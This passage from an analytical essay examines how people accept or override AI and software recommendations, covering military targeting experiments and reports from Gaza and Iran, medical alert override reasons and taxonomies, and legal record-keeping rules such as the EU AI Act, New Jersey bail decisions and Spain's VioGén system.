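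The larger gap at high civilian harm could come from a moral objection to letting a machine propose such strikes, or from mild distrust of the system. In a rough model, an officer approves a strike when the chance that the target is genuine, multiplied by its military value, exceeds the expected civilian harm. The officer puts that chance at 90% when a person identified the target and 80% when the system did. If the expected harm counts for half as much as the target's full military value, the officer approves both strikes. If it counts for 85% as much, the officer approves only the strike that a person proposed. The officer's distrust and moral views are the same in both cases, but the distrust changes the decision only when the harm is high.

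Officers may also hesitate because they expect harsher criticism for killing civilians on a machine's advice. Approval rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the soldiers were wrong to hesitate. A soldier who doesn't know how often unfamiliar software makes mistakes has some reason to demand more from it.

The comparison with human officers also limits what researchers can learn from the experiments about automation bias. Suppose soldiers should approve 60% of a set of proposed strikes, but approve 80% when the system proposes them and 90% when people do. These soldiers trust the system less than they trust people, but still approve too many of its strikes.

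Whether the explanations helped depends on which strikes the soldiers approved. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, highlighting work-related words made a biased system look fairer without making people's decisions more accurate. Explanations that make officers more willing to approve strikes with heavy civilian harm are an improvement only if the targets are real and the harm is not excessive.

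### Soldiers who can check the advice

The questions in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment had right answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, from an AI or a human analyst, that was right about half the time.

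Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds that Kahn and colleagues counted, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about an 18% chance.

Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

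Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Their counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and the AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, so about 519 easier rounds should have included advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected right advice. That would explain why both groups came so close to 45%, since the advice was right in about half the rounds. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but it provides little evidence of how often they reject right advice.

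The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6% for an adviser still in testing). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The public hardly responded to the description of testing. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but the "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others, so a false assurance of testing could also mislead the cadets.

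Trainee officers in Australia relied even more on what they saw themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 of them to act as a gunner protecting teammates on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated the output of software that identifies objects in video. These labels were wrong about half the time.

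The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which was sensible with labels this unreliable. But their own judgement was also poor when one stranger produced an oddly shaped camera. When the footage was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the chance of a right decision in the researchers' model was 94% if he had a rifle but only 32% if he had the camera, meaning that most participants shot an unarmed man. A correct label did not detectably improve decisions.

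The paper nevertheless describes the participants as hesitant to shoot. It reports that in clear footage they were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired. The first figure can't be correct as described, because the camera appeared in half the clips where the stranger was harmless. The numbers fit much better if 96% of the decisions to hold fire and 69% of the decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, about three in ten shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone, and the participants were too quick to fire.

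The finding that labels made no difference is also weakest for unclear footage, where soldiers most need help. After showing clear footage to 54 participants, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. When these clips showed a man with a rifle, the estimated chance of a right decision was 70% without a label, 87% with a wrong label and 90% with a right one. With only 27 participants, even a gap of 20 points could be due to chance. More of this group than of the first also said that the labels had affected their decisions.

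### Advice that people cannot check

People were much more willing to follow a machine in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 558 participants were university volunteers in the first experiment and a more varied online sample in the second. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, some marked as containing enemies and others civilians. One picture then returned without its mark. Participants had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

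When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the second experiment, they were right in 65% of cases before the robot gave its advice, but in only 41% after it disagreed. When people are right more often than not, random advice contradicts more right answers than wrong ones, so reversing those answers can push accuracy below the 50% expected from a coin toss. If 65 of 100 contradicted answers were right, reversing them all would leave only 35 right.

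Deferring to the robot was not obviously foolish given what the participants knew, although Holbrook and colleagues call it overtrust and the advice did do damage. The participants had little other information, and they never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task well above their own, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident at the start.

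Participants still showed some moral caution. They were less willing to change their minds after judging that a picture showed civilians than after judging that it showed enemies. Even so, the robot persuaded many of them to fire on a target they had first called civilian.

Lack of training does not seem to be the main reason for the high rate of reversals. The public in the aircraft experiment was also untrained, but if their first answers were right about as often as in practice, they followed wrong advice in roughly a third of the cases where it contradicted a right answer. Holbrook's participants changed their answers far more often. People in the aircraft experiment could compare a picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The Australian trainees could also see the object and catch the AI's mistakes. Nearly half the cadets with a robot or human adviser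 changed how they divided losses between soldiers and civilians, perhaps partly because a moral dilemma has no picture to check.

The experiments also differed in how participants could act on their doubts. An Israeli participant who distrusted the system could refuse the strike, which was clearly the cautious choice for the civilians nearby, but a cadet who doubted the AI's assessment of an aircraft had no clearly safe choice.

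Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting, but the two may share an important feature. An officer who receives a name that software extracted from phone records and intercepted messages often can't verify it by looking, and may never learn whether it was right. Results from soldiers who could check a wing or a rifle are a poor guide to what that officer will do.

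### The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgement. They got the facts wrong rather than deciding that the passengers' lives mattered less than the ship's safety, and would presumably have held fire if they had believed the system.

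International policy on military AI concentrates on the opposite danger, that people will trust automated systems too much. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce this automation bias. Such training is worthwhile, but requiring a person to make the final decision would not have saved the passengers of Flight 655, because a person made the mistaken decision to shoot the plane down.

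One disaster cannot show how often crews make this mistake, because the public hears about an override that destroys an airliner but rarely about a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm. The case still shows that human judgement does not always make the process more merciful. The Australian trainees' decision to shoot the man with the camera is consistent with this.

### Fast approvals in Gaza and Iran

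Reports from Gaza describe much more deference to AI than the Israeli experiments found. According to the NZ Herald, Israel's Lavender system gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender made mistakes. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

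Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But such a policy could itself lead to very fast approvals. If headquarters decides that a 90% score is enough, and the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people who score exactly 90% will not be militants. An officer who approves each name in 20 seconds will miss nearly all of those mistakes, but may be doing what headquarters asked. Training that officer to resist automation bias would achieve little while the threshold stayed the same.

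Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept, a judgment that software's prediction of a target could not settle. Common Dreams reports that the Israeli military lifted a limit on civilian harm within days, and that senior commanders sometimes approved strikes they knew could kill more than 100 civilians. It says that one AI-aided strike on the Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023 killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children. Fortune reports that nearly 15,000 Palestinians were killed in the first six weeks of the war, most of them women and children. The Israeli military said it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

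In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Georgia Tech (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, says US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the military used Anthropic's language model Claude with Maven to find and prioritize targets.

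A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't measure how long an officer had to review each strike, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. Faster systems can also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Before the war, 20 people in an American unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checks cannot use haste as an excuse.

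The pace of a campaign also isn't enough to establish what part AI played in any single strike. For the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an investigator would need to know who or what first proposed the site, how recent the information about it was, and what the approving officer saw. If officers believed they were attacking a military building, they made a factual mistake, which could have come from an old record as easily as from an algorithm. If they knew that children were inside, the investigator would need to find out why they went ahead.

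### When every strike is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that AI could make war much more destructive even if every target is genuine and an officer carefully approves each strike. Their article, *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, appears in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

Their argument starts from the fact that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, partly for moral and practical reasons and partly because they could not find them all. AI removes much of that last limit. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If the army strikes everything the system finds, the destruction moves towards the maximum the law allows.

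At 50 targets a day, the system would find 18,250 a year. If each strike were expected to kill two civilians, and two deaths were not excessive for any of the targets, the expected toll would rise from 200 to 36,500. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so officers can approve each one without deciding whether 36,500 deaths are acceptable. Better review of individual recommendations would still leave out the total.

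A list of recommended targets may also make officers see restraint as a decision. They can leave a minor fighter alone without deciding to, but once his name appears on a screen, somebody has to decline the strike and may face questions if he later kills a soldier. The penalty for deviating from a recommendation that McLaughlin and Spiess describe would then make it harder to leave a lawful target alone. Nobody appears to have tested this with commanders.

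An army needs aircraft and bombs to attack the targets it finds. If a shortage of either limits it to 100 strikes a year, a longer target list would not necessarily increase the destruction. A longer list could even reduce the destruction, because planners could choose the 100 targets with the highest military value and the fewest civilians nearby. Shereshevsky accepts that AI may also help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The argument is therefore strongest for a well-supplied army that wants to hit as many targets as it can.

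Such an army might cause just as much destruction without AI. Shereshevsky calls this a major open question, particularly for urban wars between bitter enemies, and says that the argument is theoretical, not based on data. The war in Gaza can't settle the question because, if Common Dreams is right, Israel loosened its limits on civilian harm at about the time it began striking large numbers of AI-generated targets, so either change could explain the death toll. A better test would follow one army before and after it adopted such a system, with the same rules on civilian harm and similar supplies of weapons, but those conditions rarely hold in war.

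Shany and Shereshevsky consider, among other remedies, a stricter proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could limit AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians to high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

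A fixed limit for each strike also fits their own argument poorly. With a limit of one expected civilian death per strike, 18,250 strikes could still kill 18,250 civilians. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would do more, because it would reduce the number of attacks. The most direct remedy would be to make a senior commander review the expected civilian deaths across a whole campaign and decide whether to continue, because an officer who has 20 seconds to review a single name cannot judge the total.

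## Lists of override reasons in medicine

Doctors who prescribe drugs also get more computer advice than they have time to consider, and for more than twenty years some hospitals have required them to explain their overrides. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If a rule detects a danger, an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Many systems prompt doctors who override an alert to pick a reason from a list or type one.

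*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) gives four purposes for collecting override reasons. The reasons document that the doctor knew about the danger, in case the patient later sues, and they can save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to justify an override may make the doctor reconsider it, and the hospital can use the answers to improve its alerts. These purposes can conflict, because the reason that is easiest to defend in court may not be the real one, which the hospital needs to improve its alerts.

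### What prescribers typed

In 2003 and 2004, prescribers at six Veterans Affairs medical centers had to type a reason whenever they overrode a critical alert about two drugs interacting. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, found that 53% of these overrides had no reason. The software accepted a press of the space bar as an answer. The researchers had no data on individual prescribers, so a minority of them could account for most of the blanks.

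Raters with pharmacy training judged whether each reason would help a pharmacist check the order. A useful reason showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had taken steps to limit the harm. Only 20% of critical overrides had a reason that met this standard, or about 43% of those with any reason. "Patient has been taking combination" usually failed because it didn't say whether the patient had been well. Some reasons were sarcastic, according to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a summary of the study.

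Grizzle and colleagues are probably wrong to report that 72% of all 291,890 overrides were for critical alerts. They also report that reasons were missing for 53% of critical overrides, 96% of less serious ones and 84% overall. Those three percentages are consistent only if 72% of the overrides were for the less serious alerts.

An override can be appropriate even when the doctor gives no reason for it. Grizzle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an expert panel reviewed doctors' overrides and judged 95.6% of them appropriate. Many doctors may have had a good reason but not bothered to type it.

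People comment even less when comments are optional. An alert at NYU Langone Health in New York encouraged doctors to cut back diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 or over, because intensive treatment can cause dangerously low blood sugar. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) found comments on only 764 of 66,634 alerts. Doctors disagreed with the guideline in 308 of these comments, complained that the alert didn't fit their role or workflow in 203, and mentioned the patient's preferences in 69.

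Preferences therefore appeared in 9% of the comments but only about 0.1% of alerts, and nobody knows how often they determined the decision when no comment was left. Comments were also less common when the patient was a woman or socially vulnerable, so an auditor looking for unfair treatment would have fewer comments to review for some of the patients most likely to experience it.

### What people choose from a list

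Grizzle and colleagues suggested menus as a clearer and quicker way to give reasons. Wright and colleagues studied menus at ten American healthcare organisations, where prescribers overrode 91% of drug-interaction alerts in 2016. The menus contained 177 different reasons in total, ranging from 3 at one site to 100 at another. Three types of reason made up 78% of the answers: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. But one site supplied about two-thirds of the answers, so the 78% largely reflects that site's menu.

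Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, mostly because sites used the same menu for every kind of medication alert. Prescribers chose these irrelevant reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times, or in about 4% of answers. The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because a random click on "benefit outweighs risk" looks the same as a considered one.

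Even a relevant override reason may explain very little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose a reason from an eleven-option menu. The most common choice, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which identifies who made the decision but not why. Another 37.7% had no stated reason. Staff typed their own text for less than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

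*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) found a similar problem with an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. In 88% of overrides, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These plans leave the reason for the override unclear. For example, "Will discuss with patient" could mean that the doctor wanted to know the patient's wishes or just wanted to close the alert. The typed comments included reasons missing from the menu, such as the patient being unable to tolerate the recommended drug.

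Some menus still have no option for a patient's values. Ensora Health's *Select Drug Review Override Reason* (2025) lists four choices in its prescribing software: the interaction is not clinically significant, the patient has taken the combination without a problem, the benefits outweigh the risks, or "Other: see notes". A doctor who overrides a warning to respect a patient's wishes has to choose the last option and write a note.

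### The 2024 taxonomy

Hospitals word the same override reason differently, which makes their records hard to compare. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, proposes a common set of categories. "PC CDS" stands for patient-centered clinical decision support, which includes tools that advise patients directly.

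The team found override reasons in 30 articles and collected another 150 from six organisations: three health systems, two developers of decision-support tools and one vendor of electronic records. They grouped the reasons into draft categories and then interviewed four specialists. Eight team members also did a card-sorting exercise to see how well real reasons fitted the draft categories. The team then interviewed six more people, including patient representatives, and tested the categories on typed reasons from a recent study.

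The articles covered only tools for clinicians, and existing menus had few reasons from the patient's point of view. The team therefore added some categories from interviews and from research on why patients don't follow medical advice. The result has six domains, divided into 27 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | A reason from a real system or study |
|---|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | 7 | "Patient is not pregnant" |
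| It came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | 4 | "I have not yet seen the patient" |
| The recipient disagrees because of the evidence | 4 | "Physician objection to guidelines" |
| The recipient is concerned about health outcomes | 3 | "No reasonable alternatives" |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | 3 | "Cultural concerns" |
| It is not convenient or feasible | 6 | "Cost concerns" |

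Boxwala and colleagues intended the taxonomy for analysis, not as a list for doctors to choose from on screen. A hospital would keep its own specific options, and an analyst would later sort them into the taxonomy's broader categories. For example, "Contraindication: Hyperkalemia" would go under contraindications.

The three subdomains for health outcomes are that the benefits outweigh the risks, that someone has acted to reduce the risk, and that following the advice would probably harm the patient. The first combines two grounds for an override. Its examples include "Low risk", which is a claim about the facts, and "Benefit outweighs risk", which a doctor might choose while accepting the system's estimate of the risk.

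The subdomains for values cover patients who fear discomfort, those who do not want to change their behaviour or think the change unnecessary, and those who have a cultural or religious reason. The second subdomain also combines different reasons. Evidence may persuade a patient who thinks a screening test is useless, but not one who understands the benefit and still doesn't want the test.

In a follow-up, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) revised the list to 28 subdomains and suggested short menu wordings, such as "Religious beliefs". They also added a subdomain for patients who prefer a different treatment. They described the subdomains as comprehensive and mutually exclusive, although nobody had yet piloted them in real-world settings.

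### Five overrides, sorted

Five invented cases test that description. The middle column gives the closest subdomain in either version.

| Override | Closest subdomain | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a recommended blood transfusion on religious grounds | Cultural or religious reason | Good |
| A patient with advanced cancer chooses palliative care over the chemotherapy ranked first | Prefers an alternative treatment | Good, but others also fit |
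| A doctor accepts an alert's estimate of bleeding risk but thinks relief from severe pain is worth it | Benefits outweigh risks | Partial, because doctors who dispute the estimate go here too |
| A system advises another night in intensive care, but the doctor thinks this is unfair to a sicker patient who needs the bed | None | None |
| A system advises against a referral, and the doctor suspects it is biased against patients who need an interpreter | Does not agree with or trust the recommendation | Poor, because the suspected bias disappears |

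The subdomains overlap. An analyst could also file the override for the cancer patient under fear of discomfort, or under advice that is not a priority given the patient's current health, for which the 2024 report gives "Palliative care" as an example. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore report different results.

The intensive-care case does not fit the taxonomy, which covers only the patient whom the advice concerns, the clinician's time and the hospital's resources. The subdomain "Treatment or service is not practically available" is similar, but the bed was available until the doctor gave it to someone else. An analyst using it would record the shortage but not the doctor's judgement about who should have the bed.

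In the referral case, the subdomain records the doctor's distrust, but it would also include a doctor who just dislikes the guideline. If ten doctors suspected the same bias, the hospital would see ten disagreements and might respond by explaining the guideline again. The doctors might be wrong, but if the hospital knew what they suspected, it could compare the system's error rates for patients with and without an interpreter.

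Boxwala and colleagues built the taxonomy mainly from reasons that existing systems offered, and they expect it to change. Adding "unfair to other patients" and "suspected bias" would be easy, since new categories for analysts don't lengthen the menu that doctors see. But analysts can use those categories only if the menu has a matching option or the doctor writes a comment. Some doctors may also prefer to click "Benefits outweigh risks" rather than state in writing that they suspect the hospital's software is biased.

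The follow-up's technical proposal could lose more detail. Its suggested menu options include blanks for the developer to fill in, such as "Patient concerned about ____", so the doctor might see "Patient concerned about side effects". But analysts using the recommended data format would receive only a code for the subdomain. Even "Benefits outweigh risks" and "Risks outweigh benefits" would share a code.

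### What "patient declined" leaves out

Many systems let a doctor record that the patient declined without saying why. The 2024 taxonomy places this answer outside its six domains and describes it as "not a preferred option".

Suppose four patients turn down the same scan. One has a religious objection, one can't afford it, one has no way to get to the hospital, and one wrongly believes the scan causes cancer. "Patient declined" describes all four, but only the first has clearly made a choice based on their values. The others may need financial help, transport or better information. *The Vaccine That Was Never Mentioned* warns against using refusal forms to make an unavailable service look like a patient's choice, and recommends separate entries for "recommended and declined", "unavailable on site" and "access barrier".

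For the doctor, a competent and informed patient's refusal is a complete ethical reason to override a recommendation, even if the patient won't explain the refusal. But "patient declined" doesn't show whether the patient was competent and informed. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the American Medical Association therefore recommend recording the proposed treatment, the risks of going without it, the patient's reasons and their capacity to decide, according to *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*.

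More detail can also cause problems. Some patients don't want their religious beliefs in a medical record, and a doctor who keeps asking for a reason can seem to be pressuring them. An option such as "patient understood the risks and preferred not to explain" would avoid both problems and still record what the doctor needs to know.

When AI is involved, the override reason "patient declined" could also mean that the patient objected to the AI. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* discusses patients who object to the use of a language model in their care, for example because of privacy. Such a patient might accept the same treatment if a doctor recommended it without the model's help, but "patient declined" would suggest that they didn't want the treatment.

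### The RECORDS scheme

Guidance for AI-assisted care asks for a fuller note. In October 2025, Dental Protection (2025), which supports dentists facing complaints and negligence claims, launched a framework by its dental director, Raj Rattan. One half, INFORMED, guides the decision itself, and the other, RECORDS, covers the notes. Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, an edition for doctors from the same organisation, sets out the seven parts of RECORDS:

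- **Record** the system's name and version, and how and when the clinician used it.
- **Evaluate** its purpose by describing what it was for.
- **Compare** its output with the patient's signs, history and test results.
- **Oversight**: confirm that the clinician has reviewed all the relevant information.
- **Rationale**: give the clinical reasons for the decision.
- **Document** that the clinician has explained the AI's role and limitations to the patient.
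- **Safety**: note any steps taken to prevent foreseeable harm.

Suppose an AI system marks early decay on an X-ray and suggests a filling. The dentist agrees with the finding, but the patient would rather wait than have the tooth drilled. A good RECORDS note would name the system, confirm that the dentist also found decay, explain the patient's preference and set a date for another check. A reader could then see that the dentist accepted the AI's finding but didn't follow its recommendation because the patient preferred to wait.

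But a dentist could also enter "clinical judgement" as the rationale. RECORDS has no separate place for the patient's values, and its entry about talking to the patient concerns the AI's role. Under INFORMED, clinicians should explain why they overrode an AI output, but they don't have to say whether they disputed the facts or had an ethical reason. INFORMED is also meant to help clinicians defend themselves against legal challenges, which gives them a reason to prefer clinical explanations to moral ones.

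RECORDS has one clear advantage over the usual alert menu. In *Embracing AI*, Rattan (2026) says clinicians should always document their reasons for accepting an AI's output as well as for rejecting it. If both take the same effort, clinicians no longer face the flat loss for overriding that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. Requiring reasons both ways also answers Jongsma and Sand's objection that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. However, it adds paperwork, especially when the AI is usually right.

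*Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (2026) proposes a lighter approach for hospital AI, in which clinicians could give a short reason for disagreeing without having to type. Someone would then review the disagreement, which might reveal missing context or an unsuitable threshold. The paper also recommends against automatically treating overrides as corrections when retraining the system. That precaution matters for ethical overrides. If a frightened patient gets a scan despite a low risk of heart disease, a system that learned from the override might wrongly raise its risk estimate for similar patients.

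### Alert fatigue

Any request for reasons also competes for attention with everything else on the screen. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts in one records system in 2023. If that system had required a reason for every override, staff would have had to explain about 49 overrides for each alert they didn't override.

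*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The alerts may not have caused the difference, because nurses who get more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time.

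A high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that people also override alerts because the alert is a duplicate, the patient is a known exception, or the clinician has a justified clinical reason. If most alerts are wrong, requiring staff to write longer explanations will mainly produce more meaningless entries like "CCCC".

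A better remedy is to show fewer alerts and make the remaining ones more useful. Wright and colleagues suggest using recent test results to decide whether to show an alert, and letting doctors order a monitoring test from the alert itself. Currently, a doctor who clicks "will monitor" has to remember to order the test separately. Hospitals could also require reasons only for the most serious alerts, though the evidence for this comes from single sites, according to the 2026 review that cites the British study.

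Grizzle and colleagues propose that an alert should not repeat on refills once the prescriber has given an acceptable reason for overriding it for that patient. This makes sense if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. It is riskier if the reason was the patient's preference, because someone who refused a treatment in March may want it by September.

A few specialists whom Boxwala and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 follow-up speculated that staff would answer more carefully if they believed someone would read and act on the answers, and might otherwise just pick the first option. Their speculation fits the evidence from the menus. Boxwala and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider not asking for reasons unless they have a good use for the answers. For ethical overrides, hospitals could, for example, use the answers to check whether doctors accommodate some patients'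 wishes more readily than others', which they can't do if the only recorded reason is "physician approved override".

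## Rules and proposed formats for recording why a recommendation was overridden

Rules on overrides can impose three separate duties: to let people override a system, to log each override, and to make people give a reason. Meeting one of these duties may do little to meet the others. For example, a log can show that a judge released someone at 10:15 without recording why. Hospitals usually decide for themselves whether doctors must explain an override, while New Jersey's legislature has decided this for judges by statute.

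### The EU AI Act and official guidance

The EU AI Act classes many AI systems used in policing, courts and public services as high-risk, and requires that the people who oversee them be able to disregard, override or reverse their output. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, treats these as three separate powers and reports a gap if people lack any of them or cannot use it in time. The distinction can matter because a judge can disregard a score before ruling, but a caseworker who has already opened an investigation on a system's advice needs a way to reverse that step.

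Another article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they log events automatically. Those logs must be kept for at least six months, which is short for some of the decisions discussed earlier. Allegheny County's tool, for example, predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. A European agency with a similar tool could delete its logs after six months, long before it knew how an override had turned out.

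The Act also sets no minimum content for logs from any of its listed high-risk uses except biometric identification, such as face recognition, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record and still be useless as evidence of effective oversight. If a log shows only "detain" at 10:02 and "release" at 10:15, a reader can't tell whether the judge had found a mistake in the criminal record or was concerned about a child.

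The Act comes closest to requiring reasons in its right to an explanation. Someone subject to a decision based on a listed high-risk system can, with some exceptions, ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reads the quoted words as referring to the substance of the human decision, so describing the software would not be enough. But the organisation has to explain only if someone asks, and a defendant whom a judge has released despite a recommendation to detain has little reason to ask.

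The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not require a European army to keep the kind of record that an investigator of the Minab school strike would need.

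The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper suggests that people may need to explain why they rejected an output. Where there is time, an organisation can also ask them to record their own decision before they see the system's. The paper recommends outside audits of how uncritically staff rely on a system, and a second person's review of critical decisions. It does not interpret the law, so ignoring these suggestions does not in itself break any rule.

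Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate decisions, asks whether a person can override the system and whether the department has a process for logging overrides. A department can answer yes to both questions without asking staff why they overrode the system.

### New Jersey's written explanations

In New Jersey, officials combine PSA scores with the charge to produce a recommendation on release, and a judge who departs from it must explain why. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), appeal judges criticised a trial court for not specifically explaining why it had rejected a recommendation to detain. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent another case back so that the trial court could write the missing explanation.

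The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) shows how a higher court can use such reasons. Mercedes faced one set of charges over a road-rage shooting and another over heroin. Both recommendations were against release, and on the drug charges he scored 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court and 6 out of 6 for risk of new crime. The trial judge released him with monitoring, citing weaknesses in the evidence and his family and community ties, including a young child.

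The Supreme Court examined the judge's reasons one by one. It agreed that the PSA had wrongly counted the shooting charges as already pending when the drug offence took place. But it said that, on the available information, the judge should not have treated two drug convictions as one or discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant. The judge also seemed to give little weight to nine missed court dates. The court could not tell how these problems had affected the decision, so it sent the case back and kept the release on hold.

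If the trial judge had given no reasons, the reviewing court would have seen only that Mercedes was being released despite his high scores. The reasons allowed the court to separate a factual correction from several doubtful judgements. They did not make clear whether the judge saw the child as a sign that Mercedes would come to court or as someone whom jail would harm. Likely attendance at court was the safer reason to give, because the test under New Jersey law is whether conditions of release can reasonably guard against flight, danger and obstruction of justice.

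### Spain's one-way override

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a form, the system assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme, and each level triggers compulsory protective measures. Under rules from Spain's state security office, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form misses, but the rules give them no power to lower it. The same document overstates their discretion by describing them as making the final decision, whether they agree or disagree with the system.

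The restriction is older than these rules, which took effect on June 30, 2025. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), an official guide for officers, also describes only upward corrections. However, officers have lowered a level in at least one case. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The system rated her risk as low, but officers recorded it as "no apreciado" (no risk detected) without making further inquiries. The 2025 rules abolished that level.

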